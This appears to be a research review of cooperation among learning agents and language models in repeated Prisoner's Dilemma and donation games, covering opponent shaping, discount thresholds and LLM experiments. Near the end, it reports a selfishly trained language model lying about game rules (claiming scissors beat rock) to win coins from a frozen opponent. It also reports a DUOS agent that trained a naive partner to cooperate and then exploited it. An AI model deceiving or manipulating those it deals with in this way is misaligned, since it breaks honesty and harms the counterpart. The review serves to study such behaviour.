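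Under the competing rule, *fairness-mediated team learning*, a learner adopts a change only if it serves the current goal, which is either to raise the two players' combined payoff or to narrow the gap between their payoffs. The larger the gap, the more likely the goal is to narrow it. With the setting used for this game, the chance that the goal is to raise the combined payoff is 61% when the gap is 0.1 points and about 1% when it is 0.3 points.

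McAvoy and colleagues ran each of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners until neither learner had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, although the continuation probability of 0.999 was well above this game's cooperation threshold, δ* = 0.67. When one learner used the fairness-mediated rule instead, most pairs ended up cooperating. These mixed pairs also reliably escaped mutual defection when both players began as unconditional defectors, which two selfish learners never did.

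When both players earn the same low payoff, the fairness-mediated learner aims for a higher combined payoff, so it sometimes cooperates and loses points. The resulting payoff gap then makes it aim for fairness, which discourages it from cooperating with a defector. It tends to learn to cooperate conditionally, and its selfish partner then earns more by cooperating too.

To see which rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues calculated each rule's average payoff against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They then modelled a population in which the rule with the higher average payoff becomes more common:

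- With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins because it exploits the other rule's early cooperation.
- With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over.
- After about 60 steps, the fairness-mediated rule takes over, even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first.

Selfish learners always earned at least as much as a fairness-mediated partner, but their rule still died out. A rule spreads according to its average payoff across the population, and selfish learners' average was lowered by how badly they did against each other.

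Learners needed both goals. Those given only the goal of a high combined payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally and were exploited, while those given only the fairness goal ended up with equal but low payoffs. The result also depends on the game, since selfish learning could survive in games where two selfish learners usually reach an efficient outcome by themselves.

The study shows that a designer who wants a high payoff may do better by giving the learner a goal other than maximising its own payoff. This doesn't mean that every form of concern for others beats selfishness, because the study tested one main alternative and tuned that rule's tolerance for inequality to each game (though a single setting gave similar results).

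### Partners that detect and punish defection

A tit-for-tat player must be able to tell a cooperative move from a defection. In more complex games, such as one where players collect coins on a grid, no single move is labelled as either. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents an early conditional cooperator for such games.

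Their agent first plays copies of itself to learn a cooperative policy, with the sum of both players' payoffs as the reward, and a defecting policy, with only its own payoff as the reward. During the game it starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much the partner gains from each move compared with the move the cooperative policy would have made. When these gains exceed a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy just long enough to make the partner's deviation unprofitable, then returns to cooperation.

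In the running example, the partner gains 30 points by defecting and loses 50 in each later round of mutual defection. One round of punishment is enough to deter defection at δ = 0.85, but two are needed at 0.55 and three at 0.4. At 0.375, only permanent punishment (grim trigger) is enough.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent finishes training before the game starts. Clifton and Riché extended the idea to agents that keep learning while they play, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Their *learning tit-for-tat* punishes a partner for learning the wrong thing. The agent has a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of the payoffs, and a punishment policy, which minimises the partner's payoff. It sees only the partner's moves, so it has to infer what the partner is learning.

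At the end of each 20-round episode, the agent runs a statistical test to judge whether its partner is defecting. The test compares two models of the partner's recent moves. One assumes that the partner is learning the cooperative policy and occasionally exploring, and the other is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. If the flexible model explains the moves clearly better, the agent concludes that the partner is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

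Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When one played an ordinary selfish learner, it kept punishing the learner, and both got low payoffs. The threat therefore works only on a partner that can learn that cooperating would end the punishment.

### Opponent shaping

A learner can also influence its partner's learning more directly. In *opponent shaping*, it takes into account how a change in its own behaviour will affect the partner's next update. Garrido-Merchán separates the effect of such a change on the learner's payoff into two terms:

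total effect = direct effect + (change in the partner's policy × effect of that change on own payoff)

An ordinary learner accounts only for the direct effect of its policy on its own payoff. The first opponent-shaping method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), also estimates the indirect effect, through changes in the partner's policy, by calculating the partner's next learning step.

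Suppose a shaper always defects after its partner defects and cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates. The partner currently cooperates at random in 10% of rounds. With the payoffs used throughout this report, cooperating 60% of the time after the partner cooperates, instead of 50%, would lower the shaper's payoff by 0.39 points a round, so an ordinary learner would not make the change.

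But the change also gives the partner more reason to cooperate. If the partner adjusts its cooperation rate in proportion to what it would gain, with a learning rate of 0.001, its next update raises that rate by 0.92 percentage points instead of 0.1. The difference earns the shaper about 0.47 points a round, more than it loses by making the change.

Other methods avoid predicting the partner's update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, *Advantage Alignment*, which works much like a form of tit-for-tat. When the agent has done better than expected, it gives extra weight to actions that benefit the partner, and when it has done worse, to actions that harm the partner.

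In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network, DUOS, to compute how an agent should change its policy after each match, rather than designing a shaping rule by hand. Its only inputs are the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. It was trained for a high payoff over 100 successive matches. Its initial opponents were copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%), and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (10% each). Later it also faced opponents trained to exploit it.

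A naive learner here adjusts its policy as if its partner's current policy were fixed. Lee and colleagues then froze the update rule and had a new DUOS agent play 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner. At first, each player cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%.

The agent first taught its partner to cooperate and then took advantage of it. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy alone does not explain the original result.

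This is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the reported cooperation rates imply that the naive learner earned about 0.6 points a round, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A fixed extortioner can't push a best-responder that low. The naive learner was vulnerable because it kept responding to a policy that was about to change.

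Two DUOS agents treated each other very differently and cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But in a more complex coin-collecting game, the discovered rule behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and did no shaping.

The shaper's own goal affects whether the partner benefits. In one experiment, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a language-model shaper whose payoffs made mutual cooperation its best outcome, while its partner kept the normal Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Pairs without a shaper settled on mutual defection and earned 1 point each. With the shaper, all runs reached mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 points.

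### Commitment and detection

One objection is that these partners need to commit to their strategy, because once the learner always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player would do better to defect. Garrido-Merchán notes that commitment works in game theory only if the other player can observe it, so a selfish partner's promise to keep playing tit-for-tat would not be enough.

A reinforcement learner, however, responds to the payoffs it receives, so it does not need to observe a commitment or believe a promise. The partner's policy only has to stay the same for long enough to learn from, which freezing a program's policy achieves. Compared with mutual cooperation, a partner that later breaks its commitment gains 30 points a round until the learner adjusts, and then loses 50 a round. Breaking the commitment is therefore most tempting near the end of a relationship or against a slow learner.

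Both players can do badly when both commit to a fixed strategy. If two fixed extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 40 points must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 40 points.

Players that can still adapt may avoid this. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that remember the whole 100-round game and can adapt to a partner during it. Half of their games were against other learning agents and half against fixed players with random strategies that depended only on the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves who they were facing. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, although none had committed to a strategy.

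Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages, first training agents only against the fixed players. These agents learned to find the best response during a game, which made them easy to extort. New agents trained against them learned to extort them. When two of these new agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

The agents learned to defect when the fixed players were removed from their mix of partners. They also learned to defect when told at the start whom they were facing, since they no longer had to work it out during the game. The last stage was unstable with one of the two learning algorithms, and some pairs that had begun to cooperate returned to defection.

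Detecting defection is the other difficulty. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player sees the other's moves, so tit-for-tat needs no test for defection. Learning tit-for-tat does need one, and the test must specify how much evidence to require before punishing. Clifton and Riché tested learning tit-for-tat against an exploiter that simulated this test and defected whenever it expected to avoid punishment. In their game, mutual cooperation was worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2.

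Over 4,000 rounds, a cautious agent averaged −1.41 against an exploiter that had correctly guessed its level of caution, and the exploiter averaged −0.98. A more suspicious agent averaged −0.91 against the same exploiter, whose average fell to −1.81. But suspicion also led to false alarms. Two suspicious agents averaged about −1.24 when paired, compared with −1.11 for two cautious ones.

In longer games, every combination of these agents and exploiters that Clifton and Riché tried reached mutual cooperation, so undetected defection was a temporary problem in this game. But their agents had advantages that real ones may lack. Each knew the other's rewards, could announce when it was punishing, and used the same definition of a good joint outcome.

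## Deep reinforcement learners and language models in social dilemmas

The optimiser in the founding study stored 34 Q-values and chose between two labelled moves. Larger learned agents often act in environments where the moves are not labelled, and a language model can read the value of δ in its instructions before it receives any payoff. The small-game finding that a selfish learner's behaviour depends on how its partners respond still applies well to these agents, but the threshold δ* applies much less well.

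### When cooperating is not a single move

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. In the first, Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. The shooter earns no points for the hits but can collect all the apples while the other player is gone.

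This game has no "defect" action, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies by how often a player fires. A policy counts as cooperation if the firing rate is below one cut-off, defection if it is above a second, higher cut-off, and neither if it is in between.

Trained policies of both kinds then play each other, and the four average totals take the place of T, R, P and S. A *sequential social dilemma* is a game with more than one state in which these totals meet the conditions for a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. A player must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Both reasons apply in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were of that type.

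### Why δ* has no simple formula here

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the four payoffs do not depend on the discount factor δ. In a sequential dilemma, each payoff is a discounted total over many steps, so changing δ changes all four and may also change which policies the agents learn. Substituting these totals into the formula for the threshold δ* would leave δ on both sides of the equation. There might be several thresholds or none, and agents would not necessarily cooperate above them.

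Suppose that a player who aims the beam gives up one apple now and gains two extra apples ten steps later. At a discount factor of 0.9, those two apples are worth 0.70 apples now, so the player does better not to attack. At 0.99 they are worth 1.81, so a more patient player does better to attack, which is the defecting move.

Leibo and colleagues observed this effect in practice. Their agents used deep Q-networks, neural networks that take the screen image as input and output a Q-value for each of eight actions. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. They probably did so in Gathering because removing a rival brings only a delayed reward, as in the example. Where apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone.

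These networks received only the current frame as input, so they could hardly retaliate against a partner for an earlier attack. Without such retaliation, patience gives a player little reason to cooperate.

The difficulty of carrying out a plan also matters in these games, unlike in the small game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and larger networks defected more. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and larger networks defected less.

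Lerer and Peysakhovich give a condition that comes closest to a threshold for such games. Their conditional cooperator, described earlier, can deter defection if in every state

value of mutual cooperation − value of mutual defection > (largest gain from one deviation)/δ.

In our running example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, this condition becomes 50/(1 − δ) > 30/δ, or δ > 0.375. This matches the equilibrium threshold, which also leaves out the loss from cooperating while the other player defects. In a grid game, both sides of the inequality have to be estimated for every state, and both change with δ.

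A researcher can still check risk dominance at one discount factor at a time by taking a conditionally cooperative policy and a defecting one, having each play against both, and comparing their total payoffs. The policies that Leibo and colleagues call cooperative would not work as the conditionally cooperative policy, because they rarely fire at anyone, even a rival who attacks.

### Continuation, discounting and the horizon

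Three quantities do the work of δ, and in larger systems they can come apart:

- The *continuation probability* is a fact about the environment.
- The *training discount factor* is a setting that the designer chooses for the learning rule.
- The *horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards enter the total at all, often the length of a training episode.

In the founding study, one number serves as both the continuation probability and the discount factor, and rewards count until the supergame ends. Leibo and colleagues instead used episodes of exactly 1,000 steps and a default discount factor of 0.99. At that discount factor, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 and one 500 steps away has a weight of less than 0.01, so the agents gave little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away.

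When a game ends at random and the learner also discounts future rewards, the weight on the next round is the continuation probability times the learner's discount factor. With the running payoffs, a continuation probability of 0.7 is above δ* = 0.583. But a learner with a discount factor of 0.8 gives the next round a weight of only 0.56, and should behave as if the game were below δ*. A learner that counts only the current round's reward will defect whatever the continuation probability and discount factor are.

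A fixed number of rounds does not necessarily make cooperation collapse from the last round backwards, because a learner can act on the approaching end only if its inputs show how many rounds remain. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained on games of fixed length. For endless games with a discount factor, they report no difference between training on fixed and on random lengths.

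### Does the discount setting explain the result?

Garrido-Merchán argues that researchers often attribute results to the algorithm that are due to the discount factor. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.4, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 5.0 and defecting is worth 5.67. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5. In Garrido-Merchán's view, an experiment that finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has therefore measured the equilibrium threshold of 1/2, not a property of the algorithm. The same argument applies to results that depend on how much of the past a policy can remember.

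The argument is right about 0.4. Two self-interested players can't sustain cooperation there, so a learner that defects hasn't revealed much about itself.

The case for expecting cooperation is weaker at a discount factor of about 0.6, where cooperation is possible in equilibrium but little else in this game favours it. As shown earlier, δ* is exactly 0.6 for these payoffs, and the best response to tit-for-tat at that value is to alternate. Win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any δ below 1. The stability boundary for pairs of Q-learners, discussed earlier, is 1.5, which would mean defection at every discount factor. Cooperation at 0.6 would therefore be evidence about the learner's learning rule or its partner.

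Learners can also fail to cooperate far above the threshold, as some of Kasberger and colleagues' pairs of Q-learners did. Researchers can therefore learn little about an algorithm from its defection below the threshold, but a good deal from its behaviour above it, provided they hold memory and discounting fixed when they compare algorithms.

### Language models that are told the discount factor

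Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, varied the discount factor for eight language models. Nine agents using the same model played a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor. The recipient could only post a public message about the donor, which later partners would read. Reputation can sustain cooperation in this game once the discount factor reaches the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2.

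Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own discounted total, and they included the discount factor. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. The last column comes from a version in which the agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds.

| Model | Endless, 0.1 | Endless, 0.5 | Endless, 0.99 | Known end, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
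| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (not thinking) | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |

Seven of the eight models gave more often at 0.99 than at 0.1. The first two switched almost completely from not giving to giving between 0.1 and 0.5, which lie on either side of the threshold. GPT-4o mini nearly always gave. The averages for some models are imprecise, with standard errors of 20 points or more. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025.

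The discount factor mattered only when partners could respond to a donor's choice. When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages but kept the discount factor at 0.99, the first four models in the table never gave. Without the messages, nobody could reward or punish a donor, so never giving maximised the donor's payoff.

Other experiments have found less consistent behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models that a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, which makes δ 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values are above δ* = 0.6, and the third is below even the equilibrium threshold. At δ = 0.25, Google's Gemini switched to defection, as a payoff-maximiser should, but OpenAI's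 model kept cooperating. They ran each tournament only once.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, all of which defected in one-round dilemmas. When two models played each other repeatedly, the continuation probability made little difference to how much they cooperated. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium from a continuation probability of 0.5 and risk dominant from 0.67. The models' weak response is not necessarily a mistake, because a payoff-maximiser has no reason to react to changes that stay on one side of its switching point.

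Some language models do not respond as people do to a much larger change in incentives. Changing partners removes most of the reward for cooperating. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, a Gemma model's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and a Phi model's rose from 28% to 50%.

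### Calculating from δ or learning from payoffs

Nobody told the optimiser the continuation probability, δ, and its choices changed only because its payoffs did. The instructions gave the models in the donation game a discount factor, but the game lasted 36 rounds whatever its value. Each agent decided whether to give only four times, so it had almost no experience to learn from. The models' response to the discount factor must therefore have come from reading it.

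The explanations that the models wrote fit this. At 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode wrote that heavy discounting made immediate gains more valuable, and defected. At 0.5, it put the value of cooperating at about 2 and that of defecting at about −0.333. The first number is correct. Donors and recipients swap roles each time they play, so if everyone gives, a donor's total is

−1 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 5 − … = 2.

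The second number is the total for a player that defects once and then keeps giving while nobody gives to it. That player would do better to stop giving, but its total would then be 0, which is still less than 2. So the model seems to have worked through the game it was given, using a standard equilibrium test that compares a plan with a single departure from it.

The model's instructions included that test as part of their advice on finding equilibria. Zhu and colleagues later removed the advice to see whether it mattered. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini gave every time, so they didn't need it to cooperate. But this check used only the discount factor of 0.99, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have defected at 0.1 without being told how to look for a profitable departure. Zhu and colleagues also note that the models may draw on ideas about reputation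 and punishment from their training text.

Payne and Alloui-Cros go further, arguing that the models could not have relied on memory of the published literature in matches with uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents, and that the models' written reasoning helped produce their choices. The unfamiliar opponents make rote copying unlikely, but the models could still have drawn on general knowledge of game theory, which covers random endings and these exact payoffs at length.

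A model can also mention the horizon in its written reasoning but misjudge what it implies. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", and defected. Its opponent was playing a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. Against that strategy at δ = 0.75, cooperating is the best response after any history, though sometimes only slightly better than defecting. Gemini didn't know whom it was facing, and defecting would have been right against a committed defector. But it gave the 25% chance of ending as a reason to ignore the future, when the match would last three more rounds on average.

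A better test would separate the effect of a model's instructions from the effect of its payoffs. Researchers could state one continuation probability but end the games according to another, over enough supergames for the difference to affect the payoffs measurably. A model that calculates from its instructions would play according to the stated probability, while one that learns from payoffs would gradually adjust to the actual one.

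### Language models trained on their own payoff

Piche and colleagues trained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played against itself, with each player's own payoff as its reward. The instructions never named the game and called the two moves A and B, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had already learned about it from text.

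Every model's payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. Unlike the pairs of Q-learners, which start with no learned behaviour, language models start with some willingness to cooperate, and selfish training against a copy removes it.

With Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method mentioned earlier, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cooperate with cooperators and to answer defection with defection. These agents earned 2.96 points a round when paired with copies of themselves. When Piche and colleagues switched off only the shaping term, the agents earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

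This is the controlled comparison that Garrido-Merchán asks for. The game, the model, its memory and the way of counting reward were the same, so the discount setting can't explain the difference. But the method is unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs broke down when Piche and colleagues tried it on a model from another family in a harder game.

One experiment with that harder game also closely resembled the founding study, with a single selfish learner and a frozen opponent. Two players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Each player privately holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. The players exchange messages before making their proposals.

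Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. It sometimes justified its request for the coins with a false claim about which hand wins, such as that scissors beat rock, and the opponent accepted. Against a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of learner came to cooperate because the opponent punished greedy proposals.

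Agents trained to maximise their own payoff defected against a copy of themselves, exploited a gullible partner and cooperated with one that retaliated. As with the optimiser, the behaviour they learned depended on how the partner responded.

### When the horizon shortens after training

Calling a model cooperative because it cooperated in a long test is risky, as the last two columns of the donation-game table show. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode gave every time when it was told the game was endless and never when it was told when the game would end. Both versions ran for 36 rounds with the same model weights, discount factor and public messages, so only the announced horizon differed. Someone who saw only the endless version could not have predicted the other result from the cooperation rate.

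A small learner with a frozen policy would make the opposite mistake. The optimiser trained at δ = 0.85 always opens with cooperation, and none of its 17 states records how likely another round is. If it were moved to a game with δ = 0.4, it would keep opening with cooperation until somebody retrained it. This would look generous, but the optimiser would only be following an outdated policy. By the earlier grim-trigger estimate, it would lose about 22 points a supergame.

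Competition need not erode cooperation that rests on incentives. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-earning models became more common. This pressure favours defection in one-round dilemmas, but it increased cooperation when combined with repetition, reputation, binding contracts or a trusted mediator. OpenAI's model in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros shows the danger of cooperating regardless of incentives, since its steady cooperation hurt it badly among hostile opponents.

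Someone deciding whether to rely on such an agent can treat cooperation above a threshold as evidence of what it will do only while the incentives last. To learn more, they need to see how it acts when cooperating doesn't increase its payoff, such as in an announced last round. GPT-4o mini gave 96% of the time in the game with a known end, so it does cooperate without that incentive. But it may have given out of something like concern for the others, or because it failed to work out that giving didn't increase its payoff, and we can't tell which from its cooperation rate.
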